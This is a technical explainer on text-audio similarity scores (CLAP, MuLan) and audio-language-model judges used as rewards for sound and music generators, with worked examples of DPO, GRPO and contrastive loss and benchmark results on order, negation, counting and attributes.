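# Text-audio similarity scores and audio-language-model judges as rewards for sound and music generation

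## Prompts, generators and automatic rewards

A text-to-audio generator is a model that produces a sound clip or a piece of music from a written prompt. Developers first train it on captioned recordings. Since about 2024, many developers have added another stage in which the generator makes clips, an automatic scorer estimates how well each one matches its prompt, and training shifts the generator towards the kind of clip that scored well. The *reward* is the score this stage is designed to raise, and here it estimates *prompt adherence*, meaning how fully the audio contains what the prompt describes.

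A generator given the prompt "a dog barks twice, then a car drives off" can fail in several ways. A clip with two barks and no car fails on *event presence*, and one in which the car drives off before the dog barks fails on *event order*. A clip with one bark and then the car has the wrong number of barks. A clip with two barks and then a departing car, all under a loud hiss, matches the prompt but has poor sound quality. Generators also add plausible events that the prompt didn't request, as *TangoFlux* (Hung, Majumder and colleagues, 2024) describes. For this prompt, this might be a passer-by talking.

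Researchers increasingly measure these faults separately. In *RELATE*, Kanamori, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) asked listeners for separate scores from 0 to 10 for overall relevance, the presence of the described sounds, and their order. The benchmark in *AudioX* (2025) has separate sets of 500 prompts for the right sounds, the right number and the right sequence. Most listening tests collect only two ratings, overall quality (OVL) and relevance to the text (REL), which can rank the same generators differently. When Hung and colleagues had people rate four generators, Stable Audio Open scored slightly higher than Tango 2 on quality (1,444 Elo points to 1,419) but much lower on relevance (1,268 to 1,507).

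In *BATON*, Liao, Han and colleagues (2024) had annotators check clips from Tango, a generator of the time. The annotators marked 28.4% of the clips as wrong when the test was whether the requested sounds were present, and 59.4% when the test was their order. The order prompts tended to name three sounds rather than two, so longer prompts may explain some of the gap.

### How a generator makes a clip

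Most current sound generators work on compressed audio rather than the waveform itself. A separate network encodes the waveform as a smaller array of numbers, the generator produces such an array, and a decoder turns it into sound.

A *diffusion* model learns to remove noise. Training mixes random noise into a compressed recording, and the network, given the caption, predicts the noise that was added. To make a new clip, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps. *Flow matching* is similar, but it draws a straight line between a recording x and a noise sample ε, with points x_t = (1 − t)x + tε, and the network learns to predict the line's direction, ε − x. Generation follows that direction backwards from noise to audio, often in 25 or 50 steps, compared with 200 for older diffusion models. *Token-based* generators such as MusicGen work like language models.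 A codec turns audio into a sequence of discrete symbols, and the generator predicts them one after another.

None of these objectives contains a term for whether the car is there. The network has to match a whole recording, and a bark lasting a fraction of a second is a small part of it. It can learn the link between words and sounds only from the captions, which are often poor. AudioCaps, the standard human-captioned collection, has about 45,000 training clips. According to *T2A-Feedback* (2025), its captions average 10.3 words; 17% of them mention a single event and 44% mention two. WavCaps is roughly nine times larger, but ChatGPT wrote its captions from existing text descriptions without access to the audio, so they may not describe the recording, as *SonicCaps* (2026) points out. A generator trained on such pairs regularly gets evidence that captions can name sounds missing from the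 recording or leave out sounds that are in it.

The results fit that account. Kanamori and colleagues found that relevance scores fell as prompts got longer and when prompts contained words such as "before" or "then". The pattern differed between generated clips and the original recordings, which suggests that the drop came partly from the generators and not only from a harder listening task. In *Investigating Group Relative Policy Optimization for Diffusion Transformer based Text-to-Audio Generation*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models write richer captions for the training data, which raised TangoFlux's average text-audio similarity from 0.326 to 0.546 before they applied any reward.

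In *Resonate*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained their generator longer on the best captions, those in AudioCaps. Its adherence score rose from 0.651 to 0.675, but an automatic estimate of production quality fell from 5.92 to 5.76. They attribute the drop to the recordings, many of which are noisy, so the generator learned the acoustics along with the captions. Reward training avoids this problem because it needs only the prompts, and the generator supplies the audio.

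### Why the scoring is automatic

Rewards are hard to get from human listeners because training uses so many clips. In each of five training rounds, Hung and colleagues drew 20,000 prompts and generated five clips for each, or 100,000 clips a round. By comparison, Liao and colleagues collected yes-or-no labels on 2,763 clips, and the whole RELATE dataset has 17,760 relevance ratings covering 5,460 pairs of text and audio. *HarmoniDPO* (2026) also notes that human judgments of an older model's output no longer fit once the generator has improved.

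Most prompts for sound come from AudioCaps. Hung et al. and Li et al. train on its captions, Liao et al. built their prompts from its 200 most frequent sound labels, and RELATE also takes its texts from AudioCaps. What the field knows about rewards for sound therefore comes mostly from short prompts with a couple of events. Work on music similarly relies on MusicCaps, a set of 5,521 expert-written captions.

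Two kinds of scorer supply the rewards. The older is the *similarity score*, which is the cosine between a clip's vector and its prompt's vector. The vectors often come from CLAP (contrastive language-audio pretraining), a family of models that place sounds and texts in one vector space, and the result is then called CLAPScore. MuLan is Google's counterpart to CLAP for music. Similarity scores take little compute and need no further training, which is useful when there are 100,000 clips to score. Hung and colleagues chose CLAP partly because, in 2024, they considered feedback from audio-language models too noisy for building training pairs.

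An *audio-language model* takes audio and text as input and answers in text. Researchers use one as a *judge* by giving it a clip and a question. In *AQAScore*, by Kuan, Chang and Lee (2026), the question is whether the audio contains the sound events the prompt describes, and the score is the probability that the model answers "yes" rather than "no". In *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation*, by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), the judge rates each piece of music from 0 to 10 on seven qualities, including prompt alignment, and the score is a weighted average of these ratings. Judges cost more to run. Wang and colleagues used only models with open weights because paying per query for tens of thousands of clips would have been too expensive.

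### Three uses of a reward

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains on *preference pairs*: two clips for one prompt, one marked better. Hung and colleagues pair the clip with the highest CLAP score among five with the lowest. Wang and colleagues generate six and pair each of the top two with each of the bottom two. Training compares the generator with a frozen copy of itself. For a flow-matching model, let d(x) be the trained model's prediction error on clip x minus the frozen copy's error on the same clip. The loss for one pair is

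−log σ( −β [ d(better) − d(worse) ] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls as the model improves on the better clip relative to the worse one. Token-based generators allow a more direct version, since they assign each clip an exact probability; diffusion and flow models have to use prediction error as a stand-in.

DPO uses only the order of the two scores. A pair scored 0.50 and 0.49 counts as much as a pair scored 0.90 and 0.20, so Wang and colleagues discard pairs with too small a margin. In *Crossfeed*, Lin and Lee (2026) handle the split between adherence and quality at this stage by preferring a clip only if it is at least as good on both and clearly better on one. They also build pairs by changing the prompt. For example, a clip generated after swapping the dog and the car in the text can serve as the worse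 clip for the original prompt, so no scorer has to detect the order of the sounds.

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) keeps the sizes of the scores. It draws a group of fresh clips for one prompt from the generator as it currently stands and gives each an *advantage*:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four clips of the dog and the car get rewards of 0.8 (all correct), 0.6 (one bark), 0.6 (order reversed) and 0.2 (no car). The mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation about 0.218, so the advantages are +1.15, +0.23, +0.23 and −1.61. Training makes clips with positive advantages more likely and clips with negative ones less likely. Here the clips with the single bark and the reversed order both become slightly more likely, because the clip with no car pulled the mean below their rewards. Since each reward's distance from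 the mean is divided by the standard deviation, the advantages would have been exactly the same if the rewards had differed by a tenth as much. Random variation in a scorer's rewards for near-identical clips can therefore affect the generator as strongly as real differences between clips.

Li and colleagues use groups of 24 and penalize drift from the original model. They also add randomness to each generation step, because a flow-matching sampler otherwise follows a fixed path from its starting noise, leaving GRPO no step probabilities to adjust.

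*Filtering* is the simplest use of a reward. It means scoring a large pool of scraped recordings or generated clips, keeping the top scorers, and training on them as usual. The procedure is the same whatever the score measures. *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (2026), a competition entry, trained on the best-scoring tenth of its samples, and this step contributed more than any other in its pipeline. Its reward was *TuneJury* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which was trained to predict which of two pieces people prefer, so it covers taste as well as adherence to the prompt.

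### Ranking clips of the same prompt

Researchers compare a scorer's outputs with human ratings to judge whether it is suitable as a reward. *Pearson* correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, from −1 to 1. *Spearman* correlation is Pearson correlation computed on ranks. *Kendall* correlation, if there are no ties, is the share of clip pairs that the scorer and the listeners order the same way minus the share they order differently. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the scorer ranks the listeners' preferred clip higher, with 50% as chance. For training, only pairs from the same prompt matter.

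The difference is easy to see with six invented clips.

| Prompt | Clip | Listeners (0–10) | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rain | A | 9 | 0.50 |
| Steady rain | B | 8 | 0.55 |
| Steady rain | C | 7 | 0.60 |
| Dog, then car | One bark | 6 | 0.35 |
| Dog, then car | Order reversed | 4 | 0.40 |
| Dog, then car | No car | 2 | 0.45 |

Over all six clips, the Pearson correlation is 0.49, Spearman 0.54 and Kendall 0.20. The first two are respectable by the standards of this field, but the scorer gets all six same-prompt pairs wrong. Its whole correlation comes from giving rain higher scores than the dog and the car. A generator cannot learn from that difference, because DPO only compares clips of the same prompt and GRPO subtracts the prompt's average score. For the three dog-and-car clips, the GRPO formula gives the clip with no car an advantage of +1.22 and the clip with one bark −1.22,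 so training on this scorer would teach the generator to leave out the car.

Real scorers show a milder form of the problem. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a language model that graded chatbot answers to 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference ratings at 0.47 overall but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer it scored highest out of four captured 21% of the gain from perfect selection.

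Filtering is the exception, because applying a single cut-off to a mixed pool compares clips across prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) shows this with text reward models. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt keeps the ranking within that prompt the same but changes which responses pass the cut-off. In the paper's experiments, the model with the best within-prompt accuracy selected a worse set than a model that had also learned each prompt's average rating.

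For audio, correlation with listeners' ratings may be a poor guide to how well a scorer ranks clips. Kuan and colleagues tested several versions of CLAP on RELATE. One had a Pearson correlation of 0.448 with listeners and ordered 71.0% of same-prompt pairs correctly, while another had a correlation of only 0.379 but ordered 76.0% correctly. On pairs from BATON, the version with the higher correlation did better, so neither is clearly the better ranker. Both RELATE accuracies probably overstate how well the scorers would rank clips in training. The test left out pairs whose human ratings differed by two points or less, and it compared clips from different generators, whereas a reward in training has to separate clips that one generator made from one prompt, many of them nearly alike.

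## How CLAP and MuLan score a sound against a text

CLAP and MuLan both use one neural network to compute a vector for the clip and another to compute a vector for the prompt. The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, and the networks exchange no information before that step. The audio network therefore has to summarize the clip in at most about a thousand numbers without access to the prompt, and a detail missing from that summary cannot affect the score.

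### From waveform to score

*Large-scale Contrastive Language-Audio Pretraining with Feature Fusion and Keyword-to-Caption Augmentation* (Wu, Chen et al., 2022) sets out the steps for LAION-CLAP, a family of open models from the research organization LAION. The model takes ten seconds of single-channel audio at 48,000 samples a second, or 480,000 numbers. It first computes a *spectrogram*, a grid of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. The grid has a column for every 10 milliseconds and a row for each of 64 bands. The bands are narrower at low frequencies, roughly as in human hearing.

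The audio encoder, a transformer named HTSAT, reduces the grid to 768 numbers. It starts from weights already trained on AudioSet, a collection of about two million clips with labels for the sounds in them. The text encoder, a language model named RoBERTa, splits the prompt into at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) and also produces 768 numbers. At this point the two outputs have no relation to each other. A small two-layer network on each side, the *projection*, maps them into a shared space of 512 dimensions. Dividing each vector by its own length then leaves only its direction, and the dot product of the two results is the cosine. With e_a for the clip's vector and e_t for the prompt's:

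CLAPScore(a, t) = (e_a · e_t) / (‖e_a‖ ‖e_t‖)

The score lies between −1 and 1. Its name comes from *Parameter Efficient Audio Captioning With Faithful Guidance Using Audio-text Shared Latent Representation* (2023), which used it to detect captions that mention sounds missing from the recording. *AudioLDM 2* (2023) applied the same formula to generated clips.

Some papers set negative scores to zero. *Human-CLAP* (Takano, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) does this to compare the score with listeners' ratings, following the convention for CLIPScore, the equivalent for images. In a reward, this discards information, because clips that score −0.05 and −0.30 both get 0. If every clip in a GRPO group scores below zero, the rewards are all equal and provide no learning signal.

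### The contrastive loss

What the vectors contain depends on training, which uses batches of N recordings with their captions. Let s_ij be the cosine between clip i and caption j. The loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σ_i [ log( exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) ) + log( exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ji/τ) ) ]

The first fraction compares one clip with every caption in the batch, and the second compares one caption with every clip, which makes the loss symmetric. Training also adjusts the *temperature* τ. The smaller it is, the more a given gap in similarity counts. (Wu and colleagues print the formula without its leading minus sign, which a quantity to be minimized needs.)

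Here is a batch of three pairs with invented similarities. Each clip's own caption is on the diagonal.

| Clip | "A dog barks twice, then a car drives off" | "Steady rain" | "A motorcycle revs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, then car | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Rain | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Motorcycle | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

With τ = 0.1, each similarity is multiplied by ten before the exponential. For the dog-and-car clip, the three exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 7.4. Its own caption has a share of 148.4/158.5 = 0.936, so its loss is −log 0.936 = 0.066. The rain clip's share is 0.985, for a loss of 0.015. The motorcycle clip has the largest loss, 0.349, because its share is only 0.705, with 26% of its total going to the caption with the car. The average loss over the three rows is 0.143. Down the columns, the shares are 0.858, 0.987 and 0.858, and the average loss is 0.107. The batch loss is the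 mean of these two averages, 0.125. Most of it comes from confusion between the motorcycle and the car, so this batch mainly moves those vectors apart.

Suppose the reversed caption, "a car drives off, then a dog barks twice", also has a similarity of 0.50 to the first clip. The batch doesn't contain that caption, so it is in none of the denominators, and the loss is 0.125 whether its similarity is 0.50, 0.90 or −0.90. If the first clip's row did include it, the correct caption's share would drop from 0.936 to 0.484, and that clip's loss would rise from 0.066 to 0.727. Training could then reduce the loss only by giving the two orders different vectors.

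Real batches are much bigger. Wu and colleagues used between 768 and 4,608 pairs. A batch of that size probably includes other dogs and other cars, so the encoders have to represent both sounds to match a caption that names both with the right clip rather than one with only a dog. For the encoders to have to represent order as well, the batch would need the same two sounds in reverse order. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *T-CLAP* that the datasets contain few such cases. Many captions also don't say which sound came first. Of the roughly 2.5 million clips in LAION-CLAP's largest training set, 1.9 million are AudioSet clips that came with labels only. Wu and colleagues turned the labels into sentences, either with a language model or with a template that begins "The sound of" and lists them.

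Yuan and colleagues tested this explanation by adding the missing captions, which they made by swapping the events in existing ones. They also added a loss term that compares each clip's true caption with its reversed one. Their model scored the true caption higher in 87% of tests, up from 56% for the LAION model they started from. Some of the gain may come from wording, since they made the test captions by the same methods as the training captions and noticed that language models tend to use certain phrases when reversing a sentence.

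Two other properties of the loss matter when the score is used as a reward. As Takano and colleagues note, the loss treats every caption as a perfect match for its recording, even when the caption leaves out half the sounds. It also treats every other caption in the batch as wrong for that recording, so if two clips are both of steady rain, training pushes each away from the other's caption even though it fits.

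### The main models

*CLAP* (Elizalde, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2022) trained Microsoft's model on 128,010 audio-text pairs from four captioned datasets, the largest being AudioCaps with 44,292. The model's vectors have 1,024 dimensions. Its spectrogram covers only 50 to 8,000 Hz, so hiss above that range cannot lower the score. The text encoder takes at most 100 characters, so text beyond that limit has no effect either. Microsoft's 2023 version used 4.6 million pairs.

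"LAION-CLAP" can mean any of several *checkpoints*, or saved sets of weights. Kuan and colleagues list the five they tested, with the training data of each:

| Checkpoint file | Training data |
|---|---|
| clap-630k-best | LAION-Audio-630K |
| 630k-audioset-best | LAION-Audio-630K, AudioSet |
| music_audioset_epoch_15_esc_90.14 | LAION-Audio-630K, AudioSet, music |
| music_speech_epoch_15_esc_89.25 | LAION-Audio-630K, music, speech |
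| music_speech_audioset_epoch_15_esc_89.98 | LAION-Audio-630K, AudioSet, music, speech |

LAION-Audio-630K is a set of 633,526 audio-text pairs from eight public sources, covering human activities, natural sounds and audio effects. When Wu and colleagues added it to training data from AudioCaps and Clotho, a smaller captioned collection, the model ranked the right recording first for 15.6% of Clotho captions, up from 12.0%, but for 32.7% of AudioCaps captions, down from 36.7%. They suggest that AudioCaps resembles the AudioSet clips used to pretrain the audio encoder, and that the new data moved the model away from those clips. Most prompts in reward training come from AudioCaps, so a checkpoint with broader training does not necessarily score them better.

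LAION's newest family, CLAP2, keeps the same kind of loss but uses far more data. Wijngaard, Förster and colleagues (2026, *LAION-Audio-XL*) trained it from scratch on about 365 million pairs. On a benchmark of 30 audio tasks, the largest CLAP2 model averages 53.6%, compared with 35.2% for an older LAION-CLAP checkpoint. Speech accounts for most of the gain (26.4% to 54.6%) and music for some (68.4% to 76.2%). On the six tasks with other sounds, the average fell slightly, from 28.3% to 27.9%, so these results give little reason to expect better scores for sounds like barking dogs and departing cars. Two audio-language models, Qwen3-Omni and MOSS-Audio, wrote most of the captions, so CLAP2 may share some errors with judges built on related models.

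Huang, Jansen and colleagues (2022) applied the method to music in *MuLan*. They took 30 seconds from each of 50 million internet music videos and kept the 44 million clips that were at least half music, about 370,000 hours in total. The text came from the videos' titles, tags, descriptions and comments, and from the titles of 171 million playlists, such as "Latin workout". Much of it was unrelated to the sound. A filter trained on 700 hand-labeled sentences cut the descriptions and comments from an average of 70.7 per video to 0.4, but a model trained without filtering did about as well. Such text links a recording to genre, mood, artist and occasion, but rarely describes what happens at which point in the piece.

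MuLan's vectors have only 128 dimensions. Its loss differs slightly from CLAP's in that it puts the mismatches from both directions into one denominator and leaves out the correct pair. It still compares each pair with the other pairs in the batch, up to 6,144 of them.

Google has not released MuLan's weights. Its researchers used the model in *MusicLM* (2023), a music generator, but others need a substitute. *Don't CLAP* (2026), a test of music-text models, uses LAION's music checkpoint and MuQ-MuLan, among others. MuQ-MuLan is a separate model from MuLan, so its scores are not MuLan scores.

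### Clips longer than the input window

Most of these encoders accept a fixed length of audio, and each model has its own way of handling a longer clip.

| Model | Input window | Longer clips |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft CLAP 2022 | 5 seconds | Random 5-second segment |
| Microsoft CLAP 2023 | 7 seconds | Random 7-second segment |
| LAION-CLAP | 10 seconds | Random 10-second segment, or feature fusion |
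| CLAP2 | Up to 30 seconds | Cut at 30 seconds |
| MuLan | 10 seconds | Average of the vectors of successive windows |

A random segment can miss what the prompt describes. Suppose a 30-second clip has the barks at second 2 and the car at second 25. A 10-second segment with a random starting point includes the barks 10% of the time, the car 25% of the time, and neither 65% of the time, but never both. The same clip can therefore get a different reward each time it is scored, depending on which segment is chosen.

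Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *BRACE*, measured how much this matters, using a benchmark in which a model picks the better of two captions for a recording. Over twenty runs of the same test, the F1 score (an accuracy measure, here from 0 to 100) of Microsoft's 2023 model on AudioCaps clips varied between 51.0 and 56.3. To fix this, they move the window along the clip in one-second steps and average the resulting vectors, which stops the scores from varying and usually raises them by about a point.

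Averaging over windows gives less weight to sounds near either end of a clip. A 30-second clip has 21 such windows, and a bark in the third second falls entirely within 3 of them, while one in the fifteenth second falls within 10. Averaging also discards the order of the windows. For 29-second clips, Huang and colleagues average three separate 10-second segments, and any order of the three gives the same vector.

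*Feature fusion*, an option in LAION-CLAP, shortens the whole clip to ten seconds and adds a random 10-second slice from each third of the original. The network merges the slices and combines them with the shortened version in its first layers. This covers more of the clip, but the slices are still random.

LAION-CLAP repeats a short recording as many whole times as fit in the encoder's input and fills the remainder with silence. A three-second clip with one bark therefore reaches the encoder with three barks, which can hide the error if the prompt asked for three.

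### Comparing scores across checkpoints

The loss doesn't fix the level of the scores. In the worked batch, halving every similarity and lowering τ from 0.1 to 0.05 leaves the loss unchanged at 0.125 but lowers the dog-and-car pair's score from 0.50 to 0.25. Adding 0.2 to every original similarity also leaves the loss unchanged but raises the pair's score from 0.50 to 0.70. So three models could separate the pairs in this batch equally well and give the same match 0.25, 0.50 and 0.70. A CLAPScore of 0.50 does not mean that half the prompt is present, and a generator that gets 0.50 from one checkpoint is not necessarily better than one that gets 0.40 from another.

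The level of a score is hard to interpret even within one checkpoint. No fraction in the loss contains both the 0.50 score for the dog and car and the 0.60 score for the rain, so training never compares two correct pairs directly. The gap between the two scores may reflect the kind of sound rather than the quality of the match.

Which checkpoint does better also depends on the dataset and the measure. In Guo and colleagues' test with averaged windows, LAION-CLAP beat Microsoft's 2022 model by 74.1 to 55.1 on AudioCaps clips but lost by 65.9 to 70.6 on Clotho clips. Kuan and colleagues compared two LAION versions of CLAP on RELATE. The version trained only on LAION-Audio-630K correlated better with listeners' judgments, but the version also trained on AudioSet and music ordered more pairs correctly.

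A paper that reports a "CLAP score" therefore needs to name the checkpoint file and state how it handled long clips and negative values. On ratings from RELATE, Takano and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.29 for "LAION CLAP", while Kuan and colleagues report correlations of 0.37 to 0.45 for five LAION checkpoints. The source of the difference is unclear because Takano and colleagues name the encoders but not the checkpoint, and they also excluded unreliable listeners and set negative scores to zero.

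If the same checkpoint is used for both the reward and the evaluation, a higher score after training shows only that training raised the number it was designed to raise. Evaluating with a different checkpoint is a better test, though not a fully independent one. All five LAION checkpoints in Kuan and colleagues' list have LAION-Audio-630K in their training data, so if one of them scores a sound too highly, the others may well do the same.

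## Event order, negation, counting and attributes in similarity scores

The contrastive loss does little to train an encoder to represent the order of sounds. The same is probably true of negation and counting, because captions rarely mention what a recording lacks, and an encoder can usually match a caption to its clip without distinguishing one bark from two. Researchers have tested trained models on order, negation and attributes (which source or quality belongs to which sound), but much less on counting.

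### Event order

In *Audio-Text Models Do Not Yet Leverage Natural Language*, Wu, Nieto and colleagues (2023; not the LAION-CLAP team) trained two versions of a model with CLAP's two-encoder design on 123,000 audio-caption pairs. The first used full captions and the second used only their nouns and verbs, so "A dog barks before a car drives off" would become something like "dog barks car drives". The second version did about as well at retrieval. Given a full caption from AudioCaps, it ranked the right clip in its top ten 79.6% of the time, compared with 79.8% for the first. On Clotho it did slightly better (52.4% to 50.5%). In *CompA*, Ghosh, Seth and colleagues (2023) instead shuffled the words of the test captions, which reduced how often CLAP's first choice was correct by about four percentage points on average.

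These results could mean that the models ignore word order, or only that the tests don't require them to use it. To find out which, Wu, Nieto and colleagues took 176 captions, half with "before" and half with "after", and replaced each word with the other, which reverses the meaning but changes nothing else. Their model scored the true caption higher than the altered one for the original recording about 50% of the time, the same as guessing. A variant that used a small Transformer to read the clip second by second reached 55%.

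The CompA benchmark is stricter because it also varies the audio. Its order test, CompA-order, has 400 items, built from real recordings in AudioSet. An item contains two clips, A₀ and A₁, with the same two sounds in opposite orders, and two captions, C₀ and C₁, that use the same words in a different arrangement. One caption has a tiger's growl "succeeded by" human conversation, for example, and the other has the conversation first. A hundred of the items add a third clip and caption in which the sounds overlap. Writing s(C, A) for the similarity score, an item with two clips can earn three points:

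- Text: s(C₀, A₀) > s(C₁, A₀) and s(C₁, A₁) > s(C₀, A₁). Each clip scores higher with its own caption.
- Audio: s(C₀, A₀) > s(C₀, A₁) and s(C₁, A₁) > s(C₁, A₀). Each caption scores higher with its own clip.
- Group: all four inequalities hold.

If the four scores were random and independent, each inequality would hold half the time. The two inequalities in the text point share no scores, so both would hold for 1/2 × 1/2 = 25% of items, and the same is true of the audio point. The group point requires both correct pairings to score higher than both incorrect ones, which would happen in 4 of the 24 possible rankings, or 16.7% of the time.

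Three-clip items are harder to get right by chance, because each of the three clips must be matched to its own caption out of three, so the chance of a text point is 1/27. With 300 two-clip items at 1/4 and 100 three-clip items at 1/27, the overall chance is 19.7%, the figure that Ghosh and colleagues list. For the group point they list 16.67%, which is the chance for two-clip items alone. In a three-clip item, each correct score must be higher than the other scores in its row and column, which has a 1/60 chance of happening at random, so the chance for the whole mix is about 12.9%.

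Kuan and colleagues ran the five LAION-CLAP checkpoints on CompA in January 2026. The table also shows CompA-attribute, which has only two-clip items, and CompA-CLAP, a model that Ghosh and colleagues trained for the task. All figures are percentages.

| Scorer | Order: text | Order: audio | Order: group | Attribute: text | Attribute: audio | Attribute: group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 90.6 | 91.2 | 87.4 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 79.8 |
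| Chance | 19.7 | 19.7 | 12.9 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| LAION, 630K | 21.5 | 9.3 | 4.5 | 35.5 | 17.3 | 11.2 |
| LAION, 630K + AudioSet | 19.5 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 34.5 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| LAION, music + AudioSet | 14.8 | 7.5 | 2.3 | 37.1 | 11.2 | 9.1 |
| LAION, music + speech | 17.5 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 34.5 | 9.1 | 7.6 |
| LAION, music + speech + AudioSet | 15.3 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 31.0 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| CompA-CLAP | 40.7 | 35.6 | 33.9 | 44.3 | 22.5 | 15.1 |

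On order, the LAION group scores of 1.8% to 4.5% are far below chance. That looks as if the models had learned the order backwards, but there is a simpler explanation, which these invented scores illustrate:

| Caption | Clip with the dog first | Clip with the car first |
|---|---|---|
| "A dog barks before a car drives off" | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| "A car drives off before a dog barks" | 0.47 | 0.42 |

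The first caption scores higher with both clips, perhaps because its wording is more common. This is correct for the first clip but wrong for the second, so the item earns no text point. The first clip also scores higher with both captions, perhaps because its dog is louder, so the item earns no audio point either. Half of the four comparisons are correct, the proportion expected by chance, but the item earns no points because each point requires two correct comparisons.

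These scores still slightly favor the two correct pairings, which add up to 0.92, over the two wrong ones, which add up to 0.91. An item earns its text point only if one caption's average lead over the other is smaller than half the difference between those sums. Here that limit is 0.005, and the actual lead is 0.025. The audio point has the same condition for the clips, whose lead is 0.055. This may also explain why the LAION models do worse on audio than on text. The two captions contain the same words, while the two clips are separate recordings with their own backgrounds and loudness, so one clip can easily have a large lead that has nothing to do with order.

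The audio comparison is the relevant one for a reward, because training compares clips for a fixed prompt. A scorer that ignores event order will still rank those clips, but by their other differences, so training on it would not consistently push the generator towards or away from the right order.

### Negation

A prompt such as "steady rain, no thunder" specifies that a sound should be absent. In *The Sound of Absence*, Kuan and Lee (2026) tested such descriptions on eight models: the five LAION checkpoints, two versions of the related model M2D-CLAP, and WAVE-7B, which computes its vectors with a multimodal language model.

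The NegEval-Audio benchmark reuses clips from AudioCaps and Clotho. A language model lists the sounds in a clip's caption and proposes others that would be plausible in the same scene. An audio-language model then checks that the proposed sounds are missing from the clip. A human annotator agreed with 445 of 460 checks.

In the retrieval task, each caption gains a true statement that a particular sound is absent, which shouldn't make the right clip harder to find. On AudioCaps, the models ranked the right clip first for an average of 34.1% of the original captions and 26.1% of the changed ones. On Clotho, the average fell from 16.1% to 14.4%, although one LAION checkpoint improved slightly. Some of the loss may come from the captions being longer and reworded. Kuan and Lee didn't test for this by adding a statement of similar length without a negation.

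The multiple-choice task gives a clearer result. The model scores four descriptions of one clip, and the highest-scoring description counts as its answer, so chance accuracy is 25%. The correct description can state what is present, what is absent, or both.

| Correct answer states | AudioCaps, lowest to highest model | Clotho, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| What is present | 67.4–85.4% | 41.1–75.0% |
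| What is absent | 0.2–1.1% | 1.9–7.1% |
| Both | 14.0–51.3% | 19.7–49.9% |

Random guessing on a four-way choice would give about 25% accuracy, so accuracy near zero requires a consistent error. For a clip of a dog barking and a car, the correct option might be "there is no thunder" and a wrong one "there is no dog barking". If the score depends mainly on which sounds the text names, the wrong option scores higher because the clip does contain a dog barking.

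Kuan and Lee confirmed this with clips they assembled, so they knew exactly what each one contained. They made 1,000 pairs from ESC-50, a collection of labeled five-second sounds. Both clips in a pair have the same two background sounds. One clip adds a sound Y, and the other adds a different sound of the same general kind at the same moment and volume. The clip that contains Y should score higher with the text "with Y", and the other clip should score higher with "with no Y". For the LAION checkpoints, "with Y" raised the score of the clip containing Y by an average of 0.072 relative to its partner. "With no Y" also raised it, by 0.018, so negation reduced the effect to a quarter but did not reverse it. For WAVE-7B, the two figures were 0.022 and 0.016.

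The confusion is already in the text vectors. Kuan and Lee measured how close "with no Y" was to "with Y" on a scale where 0 is the similarity to an unrelated description and 1 is the similarity to a paraphrase with the same meaning. The LAION average was 1.07, so the opposite statement was slightly closer than the paraphrase. Surface wording explains part of this, since the paraphrase also reversed the order of the other two sounds while the opposite statement changed very little. In a comparison without that weakness, adding or removing the negation moved the vector only 30% as far as replacing one of the named sounds did.

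Negation is therefore a worse problem for a reward than order. An order-blind score doesn't consistently favor the right or wrong order, but with negation the score favors the wrong audio on average, so a generator trained on "steady rain, no thunder" would get a slightly higher reward for adding thunder. The small size of the difference doesn't help much under GRPO, which rescales each group's rewards.

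### Counting

There is much less evidence on counting. CompA only rearranges the words in its captions, and NegEval-Audio varies only whether a sound is present, so neither benchmark tests counting.

The most direct test is part of a larger benchmark in *Can Foundation Models Hear What Made That Sound?* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026). It has 2,242 clips in 11 categories, such as sirens, doorbells and running water, which divide into 23 finer classes, some of which differ in the number of claps. Microsoft's CLAP chose the best match for each clip among 23 written descriptions. Its F1 score was 87.8% for the category but only 50.6% for the exact class.

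Much of that 50.6% could come from recognizing the category. CLAP's average recall across the 11 categories (the share of each category's clips that it assigned correctly) was 87.3%. If a scorer identified categories that well and then guessed among the finer classes, the recalls within each category would add up to 87.3% however many classes it had. Three classes, for example, would get 29.1% each. The average over all 23 classes would then be 11 × 87.3 / 23 = 41.8%. CLAP's actual average was 54.2%, which is better than guessing, though not by a wide margin. This average also covers types of siren, the surface someone knocks on and the distance to running water, so it doesn't measure counting separately. Even a separate figure for counting claps would cover only one kind of sound.

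CLAP probably counts poorly because it averages over time. Averaging preserves roughly how much of a clip a sound fills, and two one-second barks fill as much as one two-second bark. Training would correct for this only if batches often contained clips that differed in the number of sounds and captions that stated the number. A proper test would resemble CompA, pairing a clip of one bark with a clip of two barks against the same background, with captions that differ only in the number.

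### Attributes and paraphrase

CompA-attribute has 200 items that swap sounds or descriptions between sources. In one, a baby cries while a man talks, and in its counterpart the baby talks while the man cries. About a quarter of the audio is synthetic because suitable recordings are hard to find.

The LAION checkpoints do somewhat better here than on order. All five score above chance on text, at 31% to 37%, but below chance on audio and group. Their group scores are 4% to 11%, compared with 80% for humans. The advantage over order may come from ordinary training data. A crying baby and a crying man sound different, and a large batch can contain both with captions that name them, so the loss trains the encoders to some extent to separate them. Most batches that contain "a dog, then a car" don't also contain the same sounds in reverse order.

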